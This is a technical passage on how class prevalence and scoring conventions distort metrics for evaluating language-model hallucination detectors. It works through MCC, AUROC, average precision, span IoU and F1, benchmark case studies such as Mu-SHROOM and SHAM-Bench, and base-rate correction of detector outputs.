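Researchers disagree about whether to prefer balanced accuracy or MCC. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, favour MCC. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from a European medical imaging society, gives as a reason that MCC is high only when a classifier does well on all four outcomes. For example, at 5% prevalence, the 80%/20% detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 even though more than four in five of its flags are wrong. Its MCC of 0.31 better reflects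 those errors.

MCC values from different benchmarks are not comparable because MCC depends on prevalence. Guesné and colleagues construct a case in which a model does worse on both classes in a second test set, yet its MCC and accuracy rise because prevalence drops from 90% to 60%. The same problem can affect the 80%/20% detector. Its MCC is 0.41 at 90% prevalence, while a strictly worse detector, with rates of 75% and 25%, has an MCC of 0.50 on a balanced set. MCC is therefore reasonable for comparing detectors on one test set of stated prevalence, but balanced accuracy is safer for comparisons across sets.

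### AUROC and average precision

All the scores above require a threshold. AUROC and average precision instead use the detector's ranking of the answers, and prevalence affects the two very differently.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random non-hallucinated one, with ties counted as half. It therefore stays the same under label shift, where the share of hallucinated answers changes but the distribution of scores within each class does not. A detector that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5.

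Average precision is calculated from a ranking of the answers from highest score to lowest. Each hallucinated answer gives one precision value, that of flagging it and every answer ranked above it, and average precision is the mean of these values. It approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that this curve always ends at a precision of π, because the detector flags every answer at the lowest threshold. A random scorer's average precision is about π.

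*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, compares two sets with the same 100 positive cases and the same spread of scores within each class. One set has 100 negative cases and the other has 1,900. AUROC is 0.934 for both, but average precision is 0.918 for the first and 0.463 for the second.

When most answers are hallucinated, average precision can vary only within a narrow range. At 90% prevalence, a random scorer gets about 0.90, and the worst possible ranking, with every clean answer above every hallucinated one, still gets about 0.74. This minimum is approximately 1 + ((1 − π)/π)·ln(1 − π), where π is the prevalence. An average precision of 0.92 at this prevalence could look excellent in an abstract but is barely better than chance.

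To interpret the area under the precision-recall curve, readers need to know both the share of hallucinated answers and which class is treated as positive. Kulkarni and colleagues give 0.50 as the random baseline, which is correct for their balanced HaluEval samples. On the full Begin CMU set, however, a random scorer would get about 0.83 if hallucinated replies were the positive class and about 0.17 if faithful ones were. The UniEval evaluator's score of 0.65 is worse than random in the first case and much better than random in the second.

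AUPRC values also depend on the software used to calculate them. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* compares ten tools for drawing precision-recall curves and calculating the area under them. The tools ranked classifiers differently, and some gave values that were too high. More than 3,000 published studies had used these tools.

### The dispute over AUROC

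Many papers advise against AUROC when classes are imbalanced and recommend the precision-recall curve instead. In the best-known case for this, Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated classifiers on sets with 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curve was the same for both sets. At one point on the curve, both sets had 500 true positives, but the first had 160 false positives and the second had 1,600, so precision was about 76% in the first and 24% in the second. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that a reader who sees only the ROC curve will think the second classifier is good.

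They also object that AUROC can hide differences among the highest-scoring items. Two of their simulated classifiers had an AUROC of 0.8, although one put many more true positives at the very top of its ranking. In a reanalysis of real data from programs that search for a type of gene, the program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054 on a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. Another program had an AUROC of only 0.772 but about twice the AUPRC, 0.106. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.008.

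McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general advice. They found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. Their main argument is mathematical. Take each hallucinated answer's score in turn as the threshold t, and let E be the average over all of them. Then:

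- AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π)·E[FPR(t) / (share of all answers scoring above t)]

Both measures penalise false positives, but the division in the second line makes them count for more at high thresholds, where the detector flags few answers. McDermott and colleagues illustrate this with neighbouring answers in the wrong order, where a clean answer ranks just above a hallucinated one. Correcting any such pair raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more when the pair is nearer the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter, not on class balance. AUPRC suits someone who can check only the few highest-scoring items and needs to avoid false positives. AUROC suits someone who must not miss positives, or who does not yet know how people will use the classifier.

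Their second objection is that when positives are much more common in one group than in another, AUPRC tends to reward improvements within the first group. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, selecting changes by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and it was mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The proof assumes that the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for the low-prevalence group.

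Hallucination benchmarks often combine datasets with different shares of hallucinated answers. In TRIVIA+, 14% of answers to questions about COVID-19 are hallucinated, compared with 50% for DROP. A team that picked its detector by average precision might therefore favour one that does better on DROP but worse on the COVID-19 questions, although the difference between the two shares is probably too small for the proof to guarantee this.

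Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) respond directly to Saito and Rehmsmeier in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated sets of 10,000 items in which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. AUROC was the same in each, and they argue that a measure of the classifier should not change with prevalence. Anyone who knows the class ratio can calculate precision from the true-positive and false-positive rates on the ROC curve. For people who care about the top of the ranking, they recommend partial AUROC, the area under only the part of the curve with a false-positive rate below, say, 10%. It distinguished simulated classifiers that the full AUROC could not, and it also stayed the same across prevalences. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove the influence of prevalence.

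Recent papers still repeat the older caution about using AUROC on imbalanced data. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because the false-positive rate can stay low even when there are many false positives. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier as showing that AUPRC is more informative.

The two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree mostly about what a score is for. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a user cannot learn from an AUROC of 0.9 how many flags will be correct, and McDermott and colleagues accept that this can make AUROC less useful for communication. But a user can learn this from average precision only if hallucinations are as prevalent in the test set as in the user's own data. Otherwise, the figure describes precision for a different mix of answers.

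The advice to switch from AUROC to average precision also assumes that positives are rare. In many hallucination benchmarks they are the majority, and switching there makes a detector look better, which is the opposite of the advice's purpose. AUROC is clearly better for comparing detectors across benchmarks with different class balances. Hussain and Kantarcioglu made it their main measure for this reason, since two of their six collections were about one-third hallucinated and the other four were evenly split. Precision in real use then has to be calculated separately, using the base rate.

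AUROC's stability depends on the new clean answers resembling the old ones. Richardson and colleagues tested this on a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. AUROC stayed the same when they added randomly chosen negatives, but rose when they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative. Adding those copies did not change AUPRC.

Padding a benchmark with refusals can inflate a hallucination detector's AUROC. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.75 on a set with 100 clean answers, and the builders add 900 "I don't know" answers, all of which score below every hallucinated answer. AUROC rises to 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.975 because the added answers are easier to classify, not because the prevalence of hallucinations changed. The detector is no better at judging the original 100 answers.

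### Few clean answers, or none

Even a score that in principle does not depend on prevalence has to be estimated from the available answers. The table below shows how each score changes under a label shift, its value for a baseline that flags every answer, and what happens to it when there are no clean answers.

| Score | Fixed under label shift? | Always-flag baseline | With no clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
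| True-positive rate | Yes | 1 | Unaffected |
| False-positive rate | Yes | 1 | Undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | Yes | 0.5 | Undefined |
| AUROC | Yes | 0.5 | Undefined |
| MCC | No | Undefined | Undefined |
| Precision | No | π | 1 if the detector flags anything |
| Accuracy | No | π | Equal to TPR |
| F1 | No | 2π / (1 + π) | 2·TPR / (1 + TPR) |
| Average precision | No | π | 1 |

AUROC is undefined when every answer is hallucinated, because there are no pairs of hallucinated and clean answers to compare. Precision, accuracy, F1 and average precision can still be calculated, but a baseline that flags every answer scores 1 on each. Most of the scores that would expose a useless detector therefore can't be calculated on such a benchmark. Mu-SHROOM has only a handful of clean answers, so it is close to this extreme when used to test whole-answer detection. It was built for marking spans,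 however, and answers with nothing to mark raise a separate problem in that task.

With ten clean answers, the false-positive rate can be computed but is nearly useless. Two false alarms among ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% by the exact binomial method, wider than the earlier Wilson interval of 6% to 51%. Even zero false alarms among ten would be compatible with a true rate as high as 31%.

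More hallucinated answers do not help, because they carry no information about false alarms. They do help AUROC at first, but only up to a limit. A widely used approximation for its standard error, named after James Hanley and Barbara McNeil, is:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of hallucinated answers and n₀ is the number of clean ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random hallucinated answers both score higher than one random clean answer, approximated as A / (2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random hallucinated answer scores higher than two random clean ones, approximated as 2A² / (1 + A).

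For a detector with an AUROC of 0.80, this gives:

| Hallucinated answers | Clean answers | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.014 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.019 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.052 |
| 9,990 | 10 | 0.052 |

The 95% interval for the AUROC extends about two standard errors on each side, so with ten clean answers it runs from roughly 0.70 to 0.90. Collecting another 9,000 hallucinated answers leaves it practically unchanged. When the number of hallucinated answers (n₁) is very large, the standard error is approximately √[(Q₁ − A²) / n₀], where n₀ is the number of clean answers, and only more clean answers can reduce it. In a benchmark of 1,000 answers, going from 500 clean answers to 100 reduces precision fairly little. An AUROC from a large benchmark can therefore be usable even when 90% of the answers are hallucinated.

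Small test sets can also make results near chance hard to interpret. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that all 22 of their detection methods had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on a RAGTruth sample with 153 hallucinated and 347 clean answers. They describe holding out a fifth of each collection for testing, which would leave about 31 hallucinated and 69 clean answers. With that many answers, an AUROC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.063, so its 95% range is 0.38 to 0.62, which contains all 22 results. If they scored the methods only on the held-out fifth, the results fit their conclusion that no method reliably beats chance, but they could also have missed a method with a true AUROC of 0.6.

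Balanced accuracy is similarly unstable. For the 80%/20% detector on 90 hallucinated and ten clean answers, its standard error is about 0.07, and the ten clean answers account for nine-tenths of the variance. F1 varies much less from sample to sample on such a set, which may be part of its appeal, but this is mainly because the clean answers have so little influence on it.

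## How span-level scoring treats answers with nothing to mark

Two scores are common for detectors that mark spans instead of flagging whole answers. Both compare D, the set of words the detector marked, with G, the set that annotators marked:

- **Intersection-over-union (IoU)** is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either: |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|.
- **Span-level F1** is F1 with words in place of answers: 2|D ∩ G| / (|D| + |G|).

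Suppose an answer says "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight lanes of traffic", but the source gives 1937 and six lanes. Annotators mark "1932" and "eight", and a detector marks "in 1932". They mark three different words in total and have one in common, so IoU is 1/3. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 1/2.

For a single answer, F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so both scores rank any two attempts at the same answer in the same order. This is why Huang and Lane expect the two scores to rank detectors similarly. Averages over many answers can still rank detectors differently. A detector with IoUs of 1 and 0 on two answers averages 0.50 on both scores, while one with an IoU of 0.45 on each answer averages 0.45 on IoU but 0.62 on F1.

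### Zero divided by zero

If an answer is clean and the detector marks nothing, both sets are empty and both scores are 0/0. The usual convention is to set the scores to 1 in this case. If the detector marks any words in a clean answer, the formulas already give 0.

The rule is reasonable for a single answer. Giving 0 for a correct blank would penalize a correct prediction, and leaving clean answers out would let false alarms on them go unpenalized. But the rule makes the score for a clean answer all-or-nothing. Marking one stray word in a clean answer lowers the score from 1 to 0, while marking one beside ten correctly marked words lowers IoU only from 1 to 0.91.

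The trouble starts with averaging. If π is again the share of hallucinated answers, the average over a test set is:

score = (1 − π)·U + π·O

U is the share of clean answers that the detector leaves unmarked, which is 1 minus its false-positive rate if any mark counts as a flag. O is the detector's average IoU or F1 on hallucinated answers. A detector that marks nothing has U = 1 and O = 0, so its score is 1 − π, the share of answers that are clean.

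A detector that marks everything has U = 0. Its IoU on a hallucinated answer is the share of the text that is hallucinated. If this share averages h, the detector has an overall score of πh. Marking nothing therefore scores higher than marking everything whenever π is below 1 / (1 + h). If h is one third, the two strategies score equally at a prevalence of 75%.

The rule also affects whether a team should mark a doubtful answer. Suppose the answer has probability p of being clean, and the detector's marks would score o on average if it is hallucinated. Leaving the answer blank scores p on average, and marking it scores (1 − p)·o, so leaving it blank is better whenever p exceeds o / (1 + o). When o is 0.4, that threshold is about 29%, so a team that wants the highest score should leave an answer blank even if it has a 70% chance of containing a hallucination.

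### Mu-SHROOM: marking everything

Having selected answers for hallucinations, Vázquez and colleagues expected marking everything to beat marking nothing in Mu-SHROOM. It did so on IoU in all 14 languages:

| Language | Mark everything | Mark nothing | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Basque | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Catalan | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
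| Czech | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Farsi | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Finnish | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| French | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Italian | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Swedish | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

A detector that marks nothing gets a score equal to the share of clean answers, so the third column can be used to count the "handful" of clean answers. Multiplying each language's score by its number of test answers gives a total of 57 clean answers out of 1,902, or 3%. Five languages had none. In English, a detector that marked something in every clean answer would lose at most 0.03 in IoU, so a team's IoU is almost no evidence of how often its detector would leave a clean answer unmarked.

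Marking everything also outscored 12 of the 41 teams in English. In Chinese, only six of 26 teams did better, and those six did not include the team with the best score in five other languages.

An answer is "clean" here if no character was marked by more than half of the annotators. Five English answers were clean, but apparently none was entirely free of marks. The evidence is the competition's second score, which is the correlation, across an answer's characters, between the detector's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character. Correlation is undefined when either side is constant, so the organisers gave an answer with no marks a score of 1 if the detector assigned every character the same probability. Both baselines do this, so any unmarked answer would have raised their English scores above the exact 0 they received.

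Under this second fix, a detector that marks all of a clean answer with certainty gets full credit for the worst possible false alarm, because it too assigns every character the same probability. The two baselines therefore have identical correlation scores in every language.

### SHROOM-Visions: marking nothing

The same competition series moved to answers about images in 2026. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, report results from 27 teams in four languages. Clean answers were much more common than in Mu-SHROOM, although IoU now counted a character as hallucinated if even one annotator had marked it. The systems left far more answers blank than the annotators did:

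| Language | Clean answers | Answers systems left blank | Mark-nothing IoU | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5% | 31.8% | 0.155 | 0.49 |
| French | 16.8% | 30.7% | 0.168 | 0.51 |
| Italian | 16.3% | 32.9% | 0.163 | 0.49 |
| Chinese | 25.5% | 46.0% | 0.255 | 0.53 |

The blanks included at least about 19% of the hallucinated answers in English and about 27% in Chinese. These minimums assume that the blanks also included every clean answer. If systems marked anything in clean answers, the true figures are higher.

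The overview describes the rule for blanks in two ways. Its metrics section gives 1 to items with "empty predictions or references", which would award a perfect score for leaving a hallucinated answer unmarked. Its limitations section describes an exact match instead. The leaderboard fits only the second version. Under the first, a detector that marked nothing would have scored 1 in every language, but it scored the share of clean answers. One team also had an IoU of 0.273 on the randomly sampled English answers, 29.6% of which were clean. If clean answers had earned 1 regardless of what the detector marked, no team could have scored below 0.296.

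The extra blanks could arise because weak detectors miss errors and because the scoring rule rewards blanks in doubtful cases. At least two teams used "clean gating", presumably a separate step that decides whether to leave an answer blank, and one of them called its method "scorer-aware" in its paper's title. The training data may also have contributed. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), which describes one team's system, reports that 74.7% of the English training answers contained a marked span, so about 25% were clean, compared with 15.5% in the test set. A threshold tuned on the training data would therefore tend to leave too many test answers blank.

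The test set combined answers from several sources, and the share with nothing to mark varied widely between them. In English, marking nothing scored 0.296 on randomly sampled model answers but only 0.013 on answers that people had written with deliberate errors. The team with the scorer-aware method used a detector that takes only the text as input, not the image. Ranked by correlation, it came fifth of 26 entries on the random answers and 21st on the human-written ones. The two groups differ in other ways, but a detector that is good at leaving answers unmarked can gain much more on the random answers.

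A single average IoU cannot separate a detector's ability to leave clean answers unmarked from its ability to find errors. The top English entry had an IoU of 0.444 on the random answers. It could have reached that score by leaving every clean answer unmarked and averaging only 0.21 on the hallucinated ones, or by leaving half of the clean answers unmarked and averaging 0.42 on the hallucinated ones.

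Srinivas Harish made this criticism in a competition paper titled *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*. Judging by the leaderboard, "half" is plausible for an average system. The English entries had a mean IoU of about 0.34, and correct blank predictions could supply at most 0.155 of that, or 46%. The limit is 61% in Chinese. It is 32% for the best English system, so "half" would be too high for that system.

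Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not directly measure whether a system was right to leave an answer unmarked, and suggest that future competitions add a score for this. Reporting U and O separately would provide this without extra labelling. U alone would not be enough, since a detector that never marks anything has a perfect U.

### SHAM-Bench: high scores on mostly clean answers

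SHAM-Bench uses span-level F1, which Huang and Lane appear to calculate for each answer and then average, judging by the reported scores. On Zhou's summaries, for example, GPT-5-mini without reasoning had an average precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.65. The harmonic mean of these is 0.57, but the reported F1 is 0.504. Averaging the F1 of each answer can produce this gap, but calculating F1 once from all the words could not.

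Huang and Lane also give one result for clean answers alone. Qwen3-4B, a small open model prompted to list hallucinated spans, averaged 0.13 on them without reasoning and 0.67 with it. Each clean answer scores either 0 or 1, so these averages are values of U. The model marked something in 87% of clean answers without reasoning and in 33% with it. Its overall F1 rose much less, from 0.298 to 0.442, so a reader could not tell from F1 alone that false alarms had fallen by more than half.

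Another small model, OLMo-3-7B, had the opposite fault of rarely marking anything when run without reasoning. Its score on hallucinated answers was 0.28 without reasoning and 0.39 with it.

The highest F1 scores in SHAM-Bench come from RAGTruth, where a detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth's own training data scored 0.865 on question answering and 0.835 on summaries, compared with 0.323 on FaithBench. Chen and colleagues' detector results imply that only about 18% of the answers in their RAGTruth question-answering test were hallucinated. If SHAM-Bench's version has the same share, a detector that marked nothing would still score about 0.82 on question answering.

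The fine-tuned detector thus scores only about 0.045 higher than a detector that marks nothing. Its published score is compatible with an average F1 on hallucinated answers of just 0.25, if it left every clean answer blank, or of 0.71, a good result, if it left 90% of them blank.

The share of clean summaries can't be estimated as directly, but precision and recall give some indication of it. An answer's F1 equals the average of its precision and recall only when the two are equal, as they are when both are 0 or both are 1. FAVA, a detector trained on other data, averaged 0.77 precision, 0.76 recall and 0.761 F1 on these summaries, so precision and recall must have been equal or almost equal on nearly all of them. So many perfect scores most likely came from clean summaries where FAVA correctly marked nothing, since detectors rarely match annotators' spans exactly. Marking nothing would probably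 score above 0.7 here too, so the 0.835 is also less impressive than it looks.

GPT-5-mini with reasoning had an F1 of 0.603 on RAGTruth question answering, well below the estimated 0.82 that a detector would get by marking nothing. Even if it scored zero on every hallucinated answer, it must have marked something in at least a quarter of the clean ones. Some of those marks may identify real errors that annotators missed, but they all count as false alarms.

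This one task also determines which detector ranks first on SHAM-Bench. Averaged over all six tasks, the RAGTruth detector leads GPT-5-mini by 0.518 to 0.498. Without question answering from a given context, GPT-5-mini would lead by 0.477 to 0.448.

Giving credit for blank predictions can also cause problems in training. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su et al. (2026) trained a detector on RAGTruth by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the spans it marked. They had to correct for an imbalance in rewards between the classes, probably because the detector can earn the full reward on a clean answer by marking nothing, while finding the exact words at fault in a hallucinated answer is much harder.

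### Averaging answers or pooling words

The alternative to averaging is to pool all the words in the test set and calculate F1 once. Correctly leaving a clean answer unmarked then adds nothing to the counts used in F1, so a detector that marks nothing scores 0 however many answers are clean. A false mark in a clean answer still lowers precision, but only in proportion to the number of words marked.

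Suppose a test set has 80 clean answers and 20 hallucinated ones, and each hallucinated answer contains ten hallucinated words. Detector X marks nothing. Detector Y marks all the hallucinated words, plus one word in each of 40 clean answers. Detector Z marks half of the hallucinated words in each hallucinated answer and nothing in the clean answers.

| Detector | Clean answers left blank | Average F1 on hallucinated answers | F1 averaged over all answers | F1 from pooled words |
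|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Y | 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Z | 100% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Averaging over answers ranks Y last, below a detector that marks nothing. Pooling ranks Y first, although Y falsely marks half of all clean answers. Pooling is better for exposing X and averaging for penalising Y, but only the first two columns show what each detector does.

The two methods also respond differently to prevalence. Adding more clean answers of the same kind raises the per-answer average of any detector whose U is higher than its O. It lowers pooled F1 if the detector marks anything in those answers, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Two papers could therefore both report "span-level F1" on the same benchmark and reach opposite conclusions about whether a cleaner test set is easier.

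Pooling also gives more weight to long spans and long answers. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) avoids the bias towards long spans by weighting each span equally. Recall is the average fraction of each annotated span that the detector covers, and precision is the average fraction of each predicted span that annotators marked. If these averages run over the whole test set, a wrong one-word span in a clean answer lowers precision as much as a wrong ten-word span, and correctly leaving a clean answer blank still earns no credit. This is a sensible compromise for judging where a detector places its marks, but the share of clean answers left blank still has to be reported beside it.

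## What detectors learn from mostly hallucinated training data

Researchers also train detectors on datasets in which most answers are hallucinated. These detectors learn how common hallucinations are in the data, as well as what they look like, and use both to classify new answers.

### How class shares get into a detector

Suppose 96% of the answers in a training set are hallucinated, and the detector can find nothing in them that helps it tell which ones. Training adjusts the detector's output to minimise a loss, usually one that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The average loss is then lowest if the detector gives every answer a 96% chance of being hallucinated.

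When the answers do carry evidence, the output moves up or down from there. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives:

odds that an answer is hallucinated = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often such an answer occurs among hallucinated answers as among clean ones, and π is the hallucinated share of the training set. When π is 96%, the second factor, π/(1 − π), is 24. The output then falls below 0.5 only if the answer is more than 24 times as common among clean answers as among hallucinated ones.

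Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, point out that many classifiers, including neural networks, estimate probabilities that hold only for the class proportions of their training data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes the extreme case where all classes but one are rare. A standard method for simplifying decision trees then often leaves a single node that predicts the common class for every example.

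### Two detectors with opposite training data

Huang and Lane compared detectors whose training data differed widely in how much of it was hallucinated. One is a small model trained on the English part of PsiloQA, where by their count 96% of examples contain a hallucination. Another is Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth, where most training summaries have few or no hallucinated words. The table gives the detectors' sentence-level scores, with precision and recall in brackets. The hallucinated shares come from earlier sections, and a dash means there is no direct count.

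| Test set | Hallucinated answers | PsiloQA-trained F1 | RAGTruth-trained F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, summaries | 91% | 0.906 (0.91 / 0.91) | 0.566 (0.57 / 0.57) |
| Mu-SHROOM, English | 97% | 0.898 (0.88 / 0.95) | 0.819 (0.85 / 0.81) |
| HalluEntity, biographies | – | 0.754 (0.65 / 1.00) | 0.533 (0.78 / 0.45) |
| FaithBench | 67% | 0.389 (0.30 / 0.68) | 0.349 (0.36 / 0.34) |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | – | 0.214 (0.13 / 0.64) | 0.752 (0.78 / 0.75) |
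| RAGTruth, question answering | about 18% | 0.094 (0.07 / 0.18) | 0.869 (0.88 / 0.87) |
| RAGTruth, summaries | – | 0.092 (0.06 / 0.23) | 0.845 (0.85 / 0.84) |

On Zhou's summaries, the PsiloQA-trained detector has the highest F1 of any method tested, ahead of GPT-5-mini with reasoning (0.885), but flagging every summary would score about the same. The summaries average 20 words, and every method's precision matches its recall to within 0.01, so nearly all the summaries must be one sentence long. The F1 of a one-sentence summary is 1 if the detector is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average F1 is therefore just accuracy, and flagging every summary is 91% accurate.

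The detector's F1 on RAGTruth's summaries is about a tenth of that, but its behaviour seems to change very little. A detector that marks every sentence has a recall of 1 on each hallucinated answer, and SHAM-Bench appears to score its recall as 0 on each clean one, so its average recall equals the share of hallucinated answers. The PsiloQA-trained detector's recall is within about 0.02 of that share on all four test sets where the share is known. If it also marks nearly everything in RAGTruth's summaries, about 23% of those summaries are hallucinated.

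Its word-level precision supports this. A detector that marks every word has an average precision equal to the average share of hallucinated words. This detector's precision is 0.47 on Zhou's summaries, where 46.6% of the words are hallucinated, 0.16 on FaithBench (15.4%), and 0.03 on RAGTruth's summaries (3.0%). Precision and share differ by no more than about 0.02 on eight of the nine test sets. The exception is Mu-SHROOM, where precision is 0.46 although only 32.6% of the words are hallucinated.

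The fall in F1 from 0.906 to 0.092 comes mostly from the change in hallucination prevalence. The detector flags nearly every answer in both sets, but only the second set has enough clean answers for this to lower F1 substantially.

The RAGTruth-trained detector makes the opposite error and misses hallucinations. It was right on 57% of Zhou's summaries, so it must have missed 38% to 48% of the hallucinated ones, depending on how it treated the clean 9%. This is a weakness, but the difference in prevalence exaggerates the contrast with its 0.845 on RAGTruth's summaries. If F1 is treated as accuracy there too, a detector that caught 53% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 6% of clean ones would match both scores. That calculation is rough, because RAGTruth's summaries have several sentences and a detector can earn partial credit on them. Even so, the two scores alone are weak evidence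 that the detector works better on familiar data.

Huang and Lane attribute both patterns to the training distributions, and their plots show that each detector predicts hallucinations at rates similar to those in its training set. Class shares are probably only part of the cause. LettuceDetect, a smaller model also trained on RAGTruth, was right on about 85% of Zhou's summaries, so it must have caught at least 83% of the hallucinated ones. Of two models trained on the same data, one therefore missed far more hallucinations than the other.

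The kinds of answers also differ. PsiloQA consists of answers that models gave to factual questions without a source, and many of its hallucinated spans are only a few words long. Mu-SHROOM's answers are similar and come from the same models, and the detector identifies the incorrect words in them. It marks nearly everything as hallucinated in summaries and in answers based on a supplied text, which were absent from its training data. Unfamiliar text may have raised its outputs as much as the 96% did, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

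Rykov and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, training the same multilingual model on RAGTruth's question-answering data, on English PsiloQA or on both. Its intersection-over-union on English Mu-SHROOM was 0.40 with RAGTruth, 0.59 with PsiloQA and 0.56 with both. They present this as evidence that training on PsiloQA transfers better to other data, possibly because PsiloQA is larger. But Mu-SHROOM has almost no clean answers, so marking too much text as hallucinated lowers a detector's score only slightly there. A fair test would also include a mostly clean dataset that resembles neither training set.

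### Tuning a threshold has the same effect

A detector with no training set can still be influenced by class shares through its threshold, which teams often choose to maximize F1 on a validation set. If the detector's outputs are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest attainable F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged answers and the number of hallucinated answers. Flagging one more answer, with probability p of being hallucinated, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1.

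*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) concludes that the best threshold for F1 is never above 0.5, and that if a classifier gives every item the same score, the best policy is to flag everything.

The effect is also large for a moderately good detector, such as one with an AUROC of 0.80 whose scores follow normal distributions of equal spread in the two classes. If a team tunes its threshold for F1 on a validation set that is 90% hallucinated, the detector will flag 99% of hallucinated answers and 91% of clean ones. If the validation set is 10% hallucinated, the same detector, with the same scores, will flag 47% of hallucinated answers and 10% of clean ones. On data where 10% of answers are hallucinated, the first threshold would give a precision of 11%, barely better than choosing answers at random.

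Something similar appears to have happened with PsiloQA. Rykov and colleagues tested three untrained methods that score each word by the model's uncertainty about it, and tuned a threshold for each language on the validation set. In English, all three had the same intersection-over-union, 45.69%, and they also tied in Czech, Finnish and Hindi. Yet their average precision in English ranged from 59% to 64%, so they ranked the words differently.

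Three different rankings are unlikely to produce the same score to two decimal places unless the thresholds made them all mark the same text. In English, where few answers are free of hallucinations, they most likely marked all of it. If so, the intersection-over-union scores measure the hallucinated share of the text, and only average precision would show any difference between the methods.

### Correcting for a new base rate

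If only the class shares change between training and use, a simple formula corrects the detector's outputs. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives:

log odds of hallucination = log likelihood ratio + log(π / (1 − π))

The likelihood ratio compares how often an answer occurs within each class, so a pure label shift leaves it unchanged. Only the last term has to be replaced. Write p for the detector's output, π for the hallucinated share in training, b for the base rate in use, and logit(x) for log(x / (1 − x)). The corrected output p′ satisfies:

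logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(b) − logit(π)

Elkan proved an equivalent formula for two classes. Saerens and colleagues give the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a whole-answer detector is trained on data where 96% of answers are hallucinated and used where 10% are. The log odds of 96% are 3.18 and those of 10% are −2.20, so the correction subtracts 5.38 from the log odds of every output. An output of 0.5 has log odds of 0, which become −5.38, a probability of about 0.005. Equivalently, the correction divides the odds by 24 to remove the training share and by 9 to add the new base rate, so it divides them by 216 in total.

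| Detector's output | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 |

The detector outputs 0.96 when it has no evidence either way, so that output becomes 0.10, the new base rate. An answer is more likely than not to be hallucinated only if the original output is above 0.995.

The correction does not change how the detector ranks answers, so AUROC stays the same. The detector flags the same answers as it would with a higher threshold, and the correction cannot fix a detector whose scores do not separate the classes. For a detector that labels words, such as the one trained on PsiloQA, the correction would need the shares of hallucinated words instead of the shares of hallucinated answers.

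The formula requires the base rate, which a team may not know. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. Their procedure starts with the share of hallucinated examples in the training data as its estimate, corrects every output, averages the corrected outputs to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

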